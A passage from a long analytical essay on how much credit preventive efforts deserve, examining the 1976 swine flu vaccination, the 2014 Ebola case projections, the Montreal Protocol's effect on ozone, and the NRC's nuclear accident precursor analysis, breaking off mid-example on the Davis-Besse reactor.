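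Vaccination began on October 1. In November doctors in Minnesota reported several vaccinated patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal paralysis, and other states soon reported more. The government suspended the programme on December 16 and never resumed mass vaccination. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), an inquiry commissioned by the next health secretary, reports that vaccination appeared to multiply the risk of the syndrome by eleven. The risk was still only about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of death 1 in 2 million. At those rates, 40 million vaccinations would have been followed by about 380 cases and 20 deaths.

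### Why the vaccine averted nothing

The last known Fort Dix patient entered the hospital on February 9. Gaydos and colleagues describe 39 recruits who arrived later that month and had no antibodies to the virus on arrival or five weeks later. Doctors tested flu patients across New Jersey and found only A/Victoria. The new virus had apparently died out nearly eight months before the first injection. Neustadt and Fineberg found only one swine flu case in the country during the vaccination campaign that investigators could not trace directly to pigs.

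Most countries did not vaccinate against swine flu. Canada did, but stopped when the United States stopped. No pandemic occurred anywhere, so the countries that did not vaccinate serve as a comparison group. American vaccinations cannot explain why those countries had no pandemic, because there was no spreading virus for the vaccinations to block.

The reason the virus died out is less clear. It may never have been able to spread widely among people. The army may also have contained it by accident, since recruits were routinely kept in their company areas for two weeks and on the base for four. Or A/Victoria, which spread through the same barracks shortly afterwards, may have crowded it out. The vaccine therefore gets no credit, because either the threat was never real or something else ended it.

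### Whether the decision was reasonable at the time

Neustadt and Fineberg asked members of the expert committee how likely they had thought a pandemic was. Most had privately put the chance between 2% and 20%, though Edwin Kilbourne, a leading flu researcher, thought it very likely. The members did not argue about these figures at the meeting because they regarded them as personal judgement rather than science.

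The figures were also for a pandemic of any kind, which might have been mild. Someone who saw a 2% chance that the virus would spread, and a 2% chance that a spreading virus would be as deadly as the 1918 virus, should have put the chance of another pandemic that deadly at 1 in 2,500. Five days after the meeting, the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that the projections were that "this virus will kill one million Americans in 1976".

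A small chance of a pandemic can still justify mass vaccination. Based on later estimates of the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, vaccinating 200 million people would have killed about 100 of them. If the vaccine could have saved 10,000 lives in a pandemic, and the chance of a pandemic was 2%, vaccination would have saved 200 lives on average. If the only choice in March 1976 had been between vaccinating everyone and doing nothing, vaccination would have been defensible even if the side effect had been known.

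But the third choice was to make the vaccine and stockpile it. Russell Alexander, a committee member, asked what evidence would lead them to do this, and nobody answered. In *Reflections*, the last chapter of their inquiry, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that only manufacture had to start at once, and that mass vaccination could have waited for a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. This judgement doesn't rely on hindsight. The committee already knew that a pandemic was less likely than not, and Alexander was cautious because he thought nobody should put foreign material into 200 million bodies without need.

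A trigger would also have forced officials to notice that the virus had not turned up again. When Ford asked in July whether anything had changed, his health officials told him that a pandemic was still possible, with a probability "unknown", so they had no estimate to lower. If an adviser had put the probability at 10% in March, and had thought that a pandemic virus had an even chance of turning up again somewhere by July, its absence would have cut the estimate to about 5%. If such a virus had a 90% chance of turning up by December, its continued absence would have cut the estimate to about 1% by then.

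The case for vaccinating at once is that stockpiled vaccine might have reached people too late. Immunity takes two weeks to develop, and CDC staff feared that air travellers would spread the virus faster than clinics could respond. Sencer and Millar still hold that it is better to overreact when lives are at stake, and Kilbourne also stands by immediate vaccination in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. Some sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have vaccinated their people within two months of a new outbreak. Doing this nationally would have meant giving 146 million doses, enough for every adult, at about 17 million a week. The programme gave 6.4 million in its best recorded week. The officials' claim was therefore optimistic, even though a visible epidemic would have brought more people to the clinics.

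The World Health Organization (WHO) advised countries to watch and wait, which looked wise when no pandemic came. In *WHO Knows Best*, Dehner (2010) doubts that the WHO deserves much credit. Few countries could have made enough vaccine, and D. A. Henderson, who ran the WHO's smallpox campaign, later wrote that the decision was "borne of necessity". Dehner argues that waiting would have failed in a pandemic, because the surveillance network had large gaps and the pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had peaked within six months of discovery. This objection is strongest for countries that had made no vaccine, and weaker against the American option of holding finished doses while doctors across the country looked for cases.

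Officials had one more chance to reconsider on September 30, the day before vaccination began, when Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) published a cost-benefit analysis that drew on a survey of experts. Assuming a 10% chance of an epidemic, they found that vaccinating adults aged 25 and over would be worth the money if more than 59% of them accepted. A Gallup poll a month earlier had found that only 53% of Americans intended to get the shot, and in the end adults took little more than a quarter of the doses planned for them. Ordering the vaccine in March was reasonable, but offering it to every adult in October, after eight months without another outbreak, was much harder to justify.

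### How the Ebola projection worked

The Ebola epidemic was already under way when the warning came in 2014. By August 31, Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported 3,685 cases. In September, *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014) presented the CDC's projection for Liberia and Sierra Leone. Its spreadsheet model followed people day by day through incubation and about six days of infectiousness, a period that included the risk from an unsafe burial. The model divided patients into those in hospitals or treatment units, those at home with precautions that reduced transmission, and those at home without such precautions.

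Meltzer and colleagues adjusted the size of each group, its daily risk of passing on the virus, and the number of cases arriving from elsewhere until the model's curve matched the reported cases. They then ran the curve forward. It was 8.8% too high for Liberia and 7.6% too low for Sierra Leone when compared with the next eleven to sixteen days of reports, a good result over so short a period.

Meltzer and colleagues projected 8,000 cases by September 30 and 550,000 by January 20, 2015, if nobody added interventions or changed their behaviour. To correct for unreported cases, they compared the number of beds in use on August 28 implied by the model with experts' estimates of the actual number. The comparison gave a factor of 2.5, which raised the January figure to 1.4 million. They calculated the factor for Liberia on a single day and warned that it could vary by region and over time.

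The WHO's final count was about 28,600 cases in the three countries, including about 24,800 in Liberia and Sierra Leone. The projection of 550,000 was 22 times the count for those two countries. The projection of 1.4 million allowed for unreported cases. The same allowance would raise the two-country count to about 62,000 and leave the ratio nearly unchanged.

### A baseline in which nobody reacts

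A projection of this kind is extremely sensitive to the speed of growth. If cases double every T days, then after t days

cases(t) = cases(0) × 2^(t/T)

Over the 112 days from September 30 to January 20, 8,000 cases would grow to about 390,000 if they doubled every 20 days, 106,000 if they doubled every 30 days, and 56,000 if they doubled every 40 days. (The CDC's total was higher than all of these because cases in Liberia were doubling every 15 to 20 days and made up a growing share.) A moderate slowdown in the autumn, whatever its cause, would therefore have removed most of the projected cases.

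Without new interventions, only a shortage of people left to infect could slow the epidemic in the model, and that had little effect until 40% to 50% of the population had caught the virus. People would have reacted long before that. The model projected that about one person in 19 would have been infected by January 20, or one in seven after correcting for unreported cases. Families who saw their neighbours die after nursing a patient or washing a body would have begun to keep their distance, even if no foreign help had arrived. A counterfactual has to include those reactions, so the difference of 525,000 cases between the projection and the final count does not measure what the international response averted.

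Meltzer and colleagues warned that people might spontaneously change how they cared for the sick and buried the dead. They suggested that projections of about three months might be more appropriate, though their own ran for nearly five months beyond the data. Some reactions could also have made the outbreak worse, for example if people fled and took the virus with them, or if full treatment units turned patients away. A baseline without reactions might therefore even have been too low for a few weeks, but over five months of uninterrupted doubling it was almost certainly too high.

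The CDC used the projection to argue for action. Its director, Tom Frieden, told reporters that "a surge now can break the back of the epidemic", according to Live Science's *Ebola Epidemic*. Action would have been justified with a much lower projection than 1.4 million cases, because even the slowest growth in the calculation above would have produced tens of thousands more cases. The response therefore deserves ex ante credit, although the projection used to publicise it was too high.

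How much ex post credit the Ebola response deserves depends on what would have happened without it. With Ebola, p, the probability that the threat is real, is 1, so the formula for the probability that the effort averted a disaster reduces to r·e / [1 − r(1 − e)]. Suppose that "disaster" means several hundred thousand cases, and that the response would stop 90% of such disasters (e = 0.9). Someone who thinks there was a 90% chance of disaster without the response (r = 0.9) should put the probability that it averted one at 89%. Someone who agrees that the threat was real, but thinks people's own reactions would have cut that chance to 30% (r = 0.3), should put it at 28%.

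### Dividing the credit

The CDC published lower estimates in January 2015. Its *Questions and Answers* (2015) attributes the difference to new treatment units, home care kits, community education and changes in behaviour. Governments and aid agencies paid for some of these, but others depended on what families decided.

We cannot tell from the case count alone how much credit treatment units and safe isolation at home each deserve. In the CDC's model, patients in either setting infect fewer than one other person on average, so different mixtures of the two can end the epidemic in much the same way. In August 2014 the model had 10% of patients in treatment units and 8% safely at home. One of its scenarios raised these shares to 25% and 45%. If, for illustration, a patient in either setting infects an average of 0.5 others and any other patient infects two, the average across all patients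 is 2 − 1.5s, where s is the combined share in the two settings. The epidemic shrinks once that average falls below one.

| What changes | Protected share | Infections per patient | New cases in the tenth round, from one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 1.73 | 240 |
| Treatment beds only | 33% | 1.51 | 60 |
| Home isolation and safe burial only | 55% | 1.18 | 5 |
| Both | 70% | 0.95 | 0.6 |

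In this example, neither change alone is enough to stop the epidemic, so the people who built treatment units and the people who organised safe burials could each truthfully say that it would have kept growing without them. Their shares of the averted cases depend on the order in which someone counts them. The beds cut the tenth round from 240 cases to 60 if they are counted first, which is 75% of the total reduction, but from 5 to 0.6 if they are counted last, which is 2%. Their share is smaller in the second calculation because the baseline already includes safer care and burial. A baseline that ignores what families would have done by themselves therefore makes the beds look far more important.

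The CDC's other scenarios give a reason to doubt that beds alone contained the epidemic. In one, officials began expanding treatment units on September 23 and had 70% of patients in them by late December. Reported cases still peaked at 1,335 a day. At that rate, the two countries would have reached their actual final count in 19 days. Unless beds opened much faster than in this scenario, either the epidemic was already growing more slowly than the CDC assumed or other changes slowed it a great deal.

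Another model, in *Ebola cases and health system demand in Liberia*, allowed the rates of hospitalisation and safe burial to change over time. That is more realistic than holding them fixed, but assigning credit still requires an estimate of how far those rates would have changed without outside help.

The timing and location of changes in transmission offer better evidence. If transmission in a district fell before its new beds opened, the beds cannot have caused that fall. Camacho, Kucharski and colleagues (2015), in *Temporal Changes in Ebola Transmission in Sierra Leone and Implications for Control*, set out to measure transmission region by region. Cases in Sierra Leone rose steeply between August and November 2014, and in December new beds opened and cases fell in many areas. This timing is consistent with the beds having helped, but families had by then lived through months of rising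 deaths, and any precautions they took would also have lowered case counts in those weeks.

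## The ozone layer and the Montreal Protocol

In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit the chemicals that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Production of those chemicals has since fallen by almost 99%, and the worst global ozone loss on record is only about 5%. As with Ebola, the threat was certainly real, and the argument is about what would have happened without intervention. All countries share one atmosphere, so no country can show what would have happened without the treaty, and researchers had to simulate it on computers.

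### Damage that came before the treaty

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, the layer of air between about 10 and 50 km up, where it absorbs the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn, skin cancer and cataracts. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Chemists developed them in the 1920s to replace poisonous and flammable refrigerants, and manufacturers later put them in spray cans, foams and solvents. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they eventually drift into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there is strong enough to split off a chlorine atom (Cl), which attacks ozone (O₃) in two steps:

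Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction frees the chlorine atom to start again, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. The loss is much faster over Antarctica. Clouds form in the stratosphere there during the extremely cold winter, and reactions on the cloud particles release chlorine from compounds that do not harm ozone. When sunlight returns in spring, this chlorine destroys much of the ozone overhead within weeks.

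The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in June 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. Almost nobody reacted until the two called for a ban on CFCs in products such as hair spray later that year. Consumers then boycotted spray cans, and the United States, Canada and a few Nordic countries phased out CFC propellants, as Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021) recount in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*. Most other countries did nothing. Scientists at the time did not expect noticeable ozone losses until the middle of the 21st century. But in May 1985 three British researchers, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two years later. Its first version required only a 50% cut in CFCs, but later amendments turned this into a full phase-out.

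People acted on Y2K and swine flu before any disaster, so some could argue afterwards that there had never been much to prevent. The ozone layer, however, was already damaged when countries agreed to the Montreal Protocol. The ozone hole nearly rules out the explanation that the threat was never real, provided that CFCs caused it. The cause was still uncertain in 1985, but the next year the atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon led expeditions to Antarctica that gathered strong evidence that chlorine from CFCs was responsible, according to MIT News' *Study*. Anyone who calls the warnings of the 1980s exaggerated because no catastrophe followed has to argue that the damage would have stayed small without the treaty.

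### The simulated world without regulation

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) estimated the damage if ozone-depleting chemicals had never been regulated. They used a coupled model, which calculates the atmosphere's chemistry, temperature and winds together because each affects the others. Ozone warms the stratosphere by absorbing sunlight, so losing ozone cools it, and colder air changes the winds and encourages the reactions that release chlorine. The researchers compared the model's simulation of past decades with observations, then ran the unregulated scenario with production of the chemicals growing by 3% a year from 1974.

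In the simulation, the world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The polar losses lasted all year instead of only in spring. By 2060, summer levels of the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes, where much of the world's population lives.

The most surprising result was that ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere stayed constant until about 2053 and then fell almost to zero within five years. As the circulation changed, the air there rose faster and cooled until it was cold enough for the same kind of chemistry that creates the Antarctic ozone hole. Someone measuring ozone only in that layer would have seen no sign of the coming collapse for nearly eighty years.

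The result for 2020 is more reliable than the result for 2065. Past observations can test the model at chlorine levels that actually occurred, but by 2065 the simulated world produces about fifteen times as much of the ozone-depleting chemicals as in 1974. No observation can show whether the model is right about when tropical ozone would collapse under those conditions. Still, it would be surprising if so much chlorine did little harm, since far less opened the Antarctic hole.

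A later simulation, led by the atmospheric scientist Paul Young in 2021, added damage to plants. Ultraviolet light stunts their growth, so they absorb less carbon dioxide and more of it stays in the air. Cosmos reports that in the simulation, uncontrolled chemicals would have warmed the world by an extra 2.5°C by 2100, of which 0.8°C came from the damage to plants. Most of the remaining 1.7°C came from the chemicals themselves, because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. If this is right, the treaty also deserves credit for preventing warming, which its negotiators were not trying to do.

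### How much depends on the growth rate

Like the Ebola projection, all these results depend on the assumed growth rate, but here the growth compounds over ninety years instead of a few months. The table shows what different rates imply from 1974 onwards. The last column gives the year in which production at each rate reaches the level that 3% growth reaches in 2065.

| Yearly growth | Production in 2020, as a multiple of 1974 | Year it reaches the same level |
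|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.5 | 2110 |
| 3% | 3.9 | 2065 |
| 5% | 9.4 | 2029 |
| 7% | 22 | 2014 |

The simulated catastrophe could occur in the early 21st century or in the 22nd, depending on an assumption about the market for refrigerators and spray cans. Michael Prather and colleagues published an earlier simulation in 1996, in which use of the chemicals kept growing at the faster rates common before the warning. Faster growth makes the damage occur earlier, so the credit for preventing it by any given date is much larger.

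Between 1960 and 1974, production of the two main CFCs grew by 17% and 12% a year. No product can grow that fast for long, so these rates are not a reliable guide to later growth. In *The importance of the Montreal Protocol in protecting climate*, Velders, Andersen and colleagues (2007) assumed annual growth of 3% to 7% for a world without the 1974 warning and 2% to 3% for a world with the warning but no treaty. They defended 3% as typical of mature markets such as refrigeration, which tend to grow about as fast as the economy.

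Their production figures suggest that 3% annual growth was not an exaggeration, at least at first. Yearly CFC production fell from about 910,000 tonnes in 1974 to 850,000 in 1979, mostly because of the restrictions on spray cans. It then grew by about 4% a year, reaching 1,170,000 tonnes in 1987, with the restrictions still in force. Any constant rate up to 2065 is much harder to defend. Growth might have slowed if manufacturers had found cheaper alternatives, or risen because of new uses, such as the self-cooling drinks cans that Velders and colleagues mention.

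The simulation by Newman and colleagues starts in 1974, so it removes the effects of both the warning and the treaty. By 1987, 3% annual growth would have taken production about 14% above its actual level. Comparing the simulated world with the real one therefore credits the treaty with cuts that consumers and a few governments had made before it existed.

Velders and colleagues separated the effects of the warning and the treaty, although they measured the effect on the climate instead of on ozone. They expressed emissions of all these chemicals as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. With both the warning and the treaty, they expected emissions in 2010 to equal 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. They estimated 15 to 18 billion tonnes without the treaty and 24 to 76 billion without either. If growth without the treaty would have been 3% with or without the warning,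 the treaty accounts for 73% of the total reduction and the early response to the warning for the rest. If growth without the warning would have been 7%, the treaty's share is only 22%. The treaty prevents the same amount of emissions in both calculations, but its share is smaller in the second because the total reduction is more than three times as large.

Even this division probably gives the warning too much credit. British scientists were already measuring ozone in Antarctica, so they would have found the hole even if Molina and Rowland had written nothing. Without the warning, chemists would have taken longer to trace the hole to CFCs, and governments would have taken longer to respond, but governments would probably have responded eventually. Velders and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios leave out any further regulation or public action.

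The simulation for 2065 has the same weakness as the Ebola projection, which is that it assumes nobody reacts. Governments do nothing for ninety years as ozone disappears and rates of sunburn and skin cancer rise, and factories keep increasing CFC production by 3% a year. Young told Lab Online, in *CFC ban gave Earth a chance against global warming*, that "we can hope that we never would have reached" the world in his simulation. Such simulations show what CFCs can do to the atmosphere, but people often mistake them for estimates of what would have happened without the treaty.

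The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that full compliance with the Montreal Protocol would prevent about 1.6 million skin cancer deaths in the United States through 2165. If a worse ozone hole would have led to the same cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals fifteen years later, most of those deaths would have been avoided even without the treaty.

### Whether falling CFCs are healing the ozone layer

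Nobody can observe the world without the treaty, but scientists can check whether the drop in chlorine is causing ozone to recover in the real one. This is hard because Antarctic ozone varies widely from year to year with the weather, so a few years of high ozone could be luck. Greenhouse gases also have an effect, because they cool the upper stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone.

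*Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) used a method that climate scientists had developed to detect human influence on temperature. The study took ten runs of one climate model with the same chemicals but slightly different starting conditions. Each run has its own weather, so averaging the ten cancels most of it and leaves the response to the chemicals. The differences between runs show how large a trend the weather can produce by itself.

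The average gave a pattern of ozone trends, called a fingerprint, for every month and every height in the stratosphere. Falling chlorine and rising greenhouse gases should raise ozone in the lower stratosphere mainly in spring, when the hole forms, and in the upper stratosphere in most months. The weather can easily raise ozone in one place for a few years, but it is much less likely to produce the whole pattern.

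The researchers then compared the fingerprint with satellite measurements from 2005 to 2018. For each month and height they multiplied the observed trend by the trend in the fingerprint, and they combined the products into one number, C. This number is large when the two patterns rise and fall in the same places. They did the same with patterns produced only by simulated weather, to see how large C gets by chance. Their test was the ratio

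S/N = C(observed, fingerprint) / standard deviation of C(weather only, fingerprint)

A ratio above 1.96 means that weather alone would produce a match that strong, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. The ratio exceeded 1.96 for the period up to 2018.

Underestimating the simulated weather noise makes any trend look more significant. Wang and colleagues found that high chlorine levels more than double the natural variation of ozone in the Antarctic spring, because a cold year now also destroys more ozone chemically. They took their noise from simulations of the present atmosphere, and it closely matched the variation in the satellite data. Using noise from the atmosphere of the 1950s and 1960s would have led them to overstate their confidence.

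Additional model runs changed only chlorine or only greenhouse gases, to separate their effects. After 2014, falling levels of ozone-depleting chemicals explained over 50% more of the match than greenhouse gases did. The chemicals' contribution was significant at the 10% level, and in some years at the 5% level.

MIT News reported that the team could say "with 95 percent confidence" that the recovery was due mainly to reductions in these chemicals. This overstates the result, because the 95% refers to the combined effect of both kinds of gas and rules out only natural variation as the sole cause. The figure comes from a significance test, which gives the probability of seeing such a match if only the weather were at work. It doesn't give the probability that only the weather was at work, or that chlorine was responsible. The probability that falling chlorine contributed is likely well above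 95%, because laboratory chemistry had already given strong reasons to expect recovery as chlorine fell.

The result also depends on the period studied. The main analysis stops in 2018 because the model does not include the Australian wildfires of 2019–2020 or the 2022 eruption of the Hunga volcano, both of which damaged ozone. When Wang and colleagues extended the analysis to 2023, the match with the fingerprint was significant only at the 10% level. They had not yet found a clear recovery in October or November. They also relied mainly on one model and recommend repeating the test with several.

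Froidevaux, Schwartz and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in measured and modeled lower stratospheric Antarctic vortex ozone*, controlled for the weather by running a model twice with the winds and temperatures that really occurred. One run used the actual decline in ozone-depleting chemicals, while the other froze their surface levels from 1998 onwards. The run with the real decline showed a slow recovery that agreed well with satellite measurements, and the frozen run showed none. Because the weather was identical in both, it cannot explain the difference. The frozen run is close to an untreated comparator, but a very cautious one, because it assumes that chemical levels stopped falling, when without any controls they would have kept rising.

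Longer records of total ozone look less encouraging. *Analysis of Antarctic ozone trends from 1979 to 2023* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that September ozone over Antarctica rose by 1.5 Dobson units a year from 2001 to 2019. Dobson units express the total amount of ozone overhead. From 2001 to 2023, the trend is close to zero, because ozone was unusually low from 2020 to 2022. The paper attributes the low ozone of 2021 and 2022 to cold temperatures and unusual circulation.

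Before 2000, September and October ozone was falling by about 6 units a year. The end of that fall is a much larger change than any recovery since, and it is what one would expect from a treaty that stopped chlorine from rising. The small size of the recovery is therefore not good evidence that the treaty has failed. Some of the fall in the Antarctic spring would have ended anyway, because chlorine had already destroyed nearly all the ozone at certain heights, but the rest of the world still had plenty of ozone to lose.

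The 2025 ozone hole was one of the weakest in decades. At its worst, 36.7 million tonnes of ozone were missing, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010, according to the World Meteorological Organization's bulletin (WMO 2026). The hole's size varies with the weather, so both the small hole of 2025 and the large ones of 2020 to 2022 are weak evidence about whether the ozone layer is recovering. The levels of ozone-depleting chemicals vary much less with the weather. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the levels over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way from where they were in 2000 to where they were before the hole appeared.

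According to the 2022 international assessment, cited in the same article, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, and may change these dates. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports new research suggesting that space debris and emissions from the use of ozone-depleting chemicals as industrial raw materials could delay recovery by up to a decade. While the chlorine remains in the air, part of the danger is only postponed, because renewed production would add more.

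### Whether the treaty caused the cuts

Evidence that falling CFCs are healing the ozone layer does not show that the treaty made CFCs fall. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that countries would have made the early cuts anyway, and that the treaty mainly formalized what governments were already willing to do. In their model, each government chooses the cut that serves its own country best, taking other countries' cuts as given. Rich countries can afford more protection, so the model predicts that they will cut more even without a treaty. Murdoch and Sandler found that this prediction fitted the cuts that different countries made in the late 1980s, before the treaty's limits could have had much effect.

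The United States stood to avoid over a million deaths, and Willi and colleagues describe the cost of cutting CFCs as so small that few consumers noticed the change. A government weighing that benefit against that cost would have wanted to cut CFCs even if no other country did. But most of the benefit to Americans depended on cuts in other countries, which American law could not require.

Ulrich Wagner, another economist, objected in 2009 that most of the emissions data behind the test were imputed, meaning that missing figures had been filled in with estimates. This is a serious problem for a comparison between countries because if the compilers estimated a country's emissions from its income, for example, a statistical test would show a relationship between the two whether or not one existed. Murdoch and Sandler defended their work in a reply.

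Better data alone would leave it unclear whether the treaty caused the early cuts in CFCs. Countries that made cuts before the treaty required them might have done so without it, but they might also have been preparing for limits they knew were coming. A chemical company that expects its product to become illegal has good reason to stop investing in it early. Under either explanation, we would expect early cuts, and larger ones in rich countries, which had more money to develop alternatives.

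Contrary to Murdoch and Sandler, Timothy Swanson and Robin Mason concluded that the treaty had made a real difference to emissions. They modelled how a country's emissions change as its income grows, and used this relationship to estimate what emissions would have been without the treaty. This approach makes the baseline explicit, but it cannot easily separate the treaty's effect from that of everything else that changed at about the same time, above all the alarm over the ozone hole. If that alarm would have led governments to cut emissions without the treaty, the comparison overstates the treaty's effect.

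The years from 1974 to 1987 offer a simpler test, because the world had been warned about CFCs but had no treaty. Voluntary action and national laws cut yearly production by about 7% in five years, but growth elsewhere then more than offset the cut. This is fairly good evidence that countries acting separately would not have phased out CFCs. But nobody knew about the ozone hole for most of that period, and governments would surely have done more on their own after its discovery in 1985 than they had before.

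Events after 1987 also suggest that the treaty mattered. In January 1988 the telephone company AT&T and its research arm, Bell Laboratories, announced a plant-based cleaning fluid that could replace half the use of one CFC within a year. They had found it after a year of research in anticipation of the treaty. Four months later American food packers agreed to phase out another CFC within a year, and by early 1989 carmakers had backed equipment that halved emissions from servicing air conditioners. Willi and colleagues note that much of the necessary technology had existed since the mid-1970s. Companies had had little reason to use it. The discovery of the ozone hole gave them some reason, but an agreement among most of the world's producers made it far more likely that a company's competitors would have to change too.

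Murdoch and Sandler's argument also covers only the first few years. Most of the phase-out came later, under amendments much stricter than the original treaty, and it eventually included every country in the world. Even if every cut in the late 1980s was voluntary, poorer countries might not have given up cheap refrigerants in the following decades without an agreement.

### The catcher and the wall

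If something else would have stopped CFCs without the treaty, the treaty is an example of what philosophers call preemptive prevention. Michael McDermott (1995) describes a man who catches a cricket ball flying towards a window, with a brick wall between him and the window. Most people at first deny that he saved the window, since the wall would have stopped the ball. McDermott points out that the man and the wall together kept the window safe, and that the wall did nothing because the ball never reached it. Most people then change their minds and credit the catch.

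In 2000, John Collins varied the example by replacing the wall with a second catcher. With this change, people are much more willing to say that the first catcher saved the window, even if the second would certainly have caught the ball. Collins argues that this is because a ball getting through a brick wall would be much stranger than a person missing a catch. The first catcher gets more credit when the backup could more easily have failed.

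The possible backups to the Montreal Protocol all resemble the second catcher rather than the wall, because they depended on people's decisions and nothing in the atmosphere would have stopped the damage. Individual governments could have banned CFCs, or they could have signed a treaty later, after the damage had grown. Governments could also have restricted CFCs to protect the climate, a possibility that Velders and colleagues mention. Each option required people to agree on something expensive for their industries, and each could have failed.

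These backups would also have acted late, and delay in replacing CFCs does lasting damage. Willi and colleagues calculated the effect of the actual delay. In their scenario, governments start replacing CFCs in 1975 with technology that was already available or soon would be. The ozone hole still forms, because too much chlorine was already on its way, but the peak level of ozone-depleting chemicals over the poles is about 30% lower and the hole closes 25 years earlier.

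A further delay after 1987 would probably have done more harm than the earlier one, because production was higher by then. If production had grown by 3% a year for another ten years, factories would have made about 14 million tonnes of CFCs in that decade, more than they had made in the thirteen years since the warning. CFC-12, one of the main CFCs, lasts about a century in the air, so more than half of the CFC-12 released in that decade would still be there in 2050. A treaty that came ten years later would therefore have prevented only part of the damage.

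How much credit the Montreal Protocol deserves depends on the disaster in question. The threat was real and the treaty was almost certain to work once countries complied, so the probability that it averted a given disaster is roughly r, the chance that the disaster would have happened without it. For the loss of two-thirds of the world's ozone by 2065, r is small, perhaps 5%, because governments would have had to ignore rising cancer rates and a growing ozone hole for most of a century. For a deeper ozone hole that lasted a generation longer, r is perhaps 80%, because a delay of ten or fifteen years would have been enough to cause it.

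## Nuclear reactor accidents and the counting of near misses

Commercial reactors in the United States have had one severe accident, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, when part of a reactor's core melted. One accident is far too few to show whether a safety rule works. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, therefore also counts precursors, which are events that went part of the way to core damage. A committee reviewing the main government study of reactor risk recommended this in 1978, and the NRC started its Accident Sequence Precursor programme the next year. Unlike the ozone simulations, which had to assume ninety years of factory output, precursor analysis starts from faults in real plants and estimates only the remaining steps to core damage.

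### From a fault report to a probability

Plant owners must report serious faults to the NRC. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 165 reports for 2024. Screening removed 141. A report is kept for analysis if, for example, the plant lost its outside electricity supply or a safety system could not have done its job. Analysts examined the remaining 24 and found nine precursors, and an inspection added a tenth.

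Core damage requires an initiating event, such as a loss of power or a leak of cooling water, and then the failure of everything that should keep the core cool. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes two calculations. If an initiating event happened, analysts calculate the conditional probability of core damage, which is the chance that the remaining barriers would fail given that event. If safety equipment was out of order but no initiating event happened, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. Either case generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if at least 1 in 1,000.

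Analysts use an event tree, a diagram that starts with the initiating event and splits in two at each remaining barrier, according to whether the barrier works. Suppose a plant loses outside power and has two independent barriers left: emergency generators that fail 2% of the time and a steam-driven pump that fails 5% of the time. In 1,000 such events the generators work in 980. The pump works in 19 of the other 20, and the core is damaged in one:

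P(core damage | event) = 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

A real event tree has many more branches, and analysts add up the probabilities of all the paths that end in core damage. They estimate the failure probabilities from tests and operating records. Such data hardly exist for the barriers that have stopped near misses in nuclear command.

Now suppose that the power stayed on, but the generators were broken for three months and nobody knew. If outside power fails once in ten years on average, the expected number of failures in that time is 0.025. With the generators broken, each failure would have had a 5% chance of damaging the core instead of 0.1%:

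Increase in P(core damage) = 0.025 × (0.05 − 0.001) ≈ 0.0012

This fault would count as a significant precursor even though nothing happened.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the barriers fail independently. Suppose that a quarter of generator failures come from something that also stops the pump, such as a flood. The generators still fail 2% of the time and the pump 5%, so separate records for each would look the same. But the shared cause damages the core in 5 events out of 1,000, and independent failures add about 0.7, for a total nearly six times the original estimate. If everything that stopped the generators also stopped the pump, the figure would be 20 in 1,000.

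A single cause has sometimes disabled several safety barriers at once. At the Kewaunee plant in 1975, resin beads from the water treatment system clogged the strainers of all three emergency feedwater pumps, which supply cooling water when the main pumps stop. At Salem in 1983, the same latch fault jammed both breakers that should have shut the reactor down automatically, and an operator shut it down by hand about three seconds later. Multiplying the failure rates of the individual pumps or breakers would have made these events seem almost impossible.

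### The hole at Davis-Besse

In early 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid in leaking coolant had eaten through the carbon steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold the full pressure, according to the NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest*. The exposed lining covered an area about four inches square, and the leak had probably lasted six to eight years. Later that year the owner found two more faults. After a leak, pumps would need to recirculate spilled water from a sump at the bottom of the building, but debris and loose paint could have blocked the sump's screen. Debris could also have wrecked the high-pressure pumps.

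The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) estimated that the three faults together had raised the probability of core damage by 6 in 1,000 over the year before the discovery. About two-thirds of this came from one path through the event tree. The analysts gave a large break a 2.6% chance during the year, about 5,000 times the normal figure. They gave the sump a 20% chance of failing after such a break, and put the chance that cooling would not recover at 80%:

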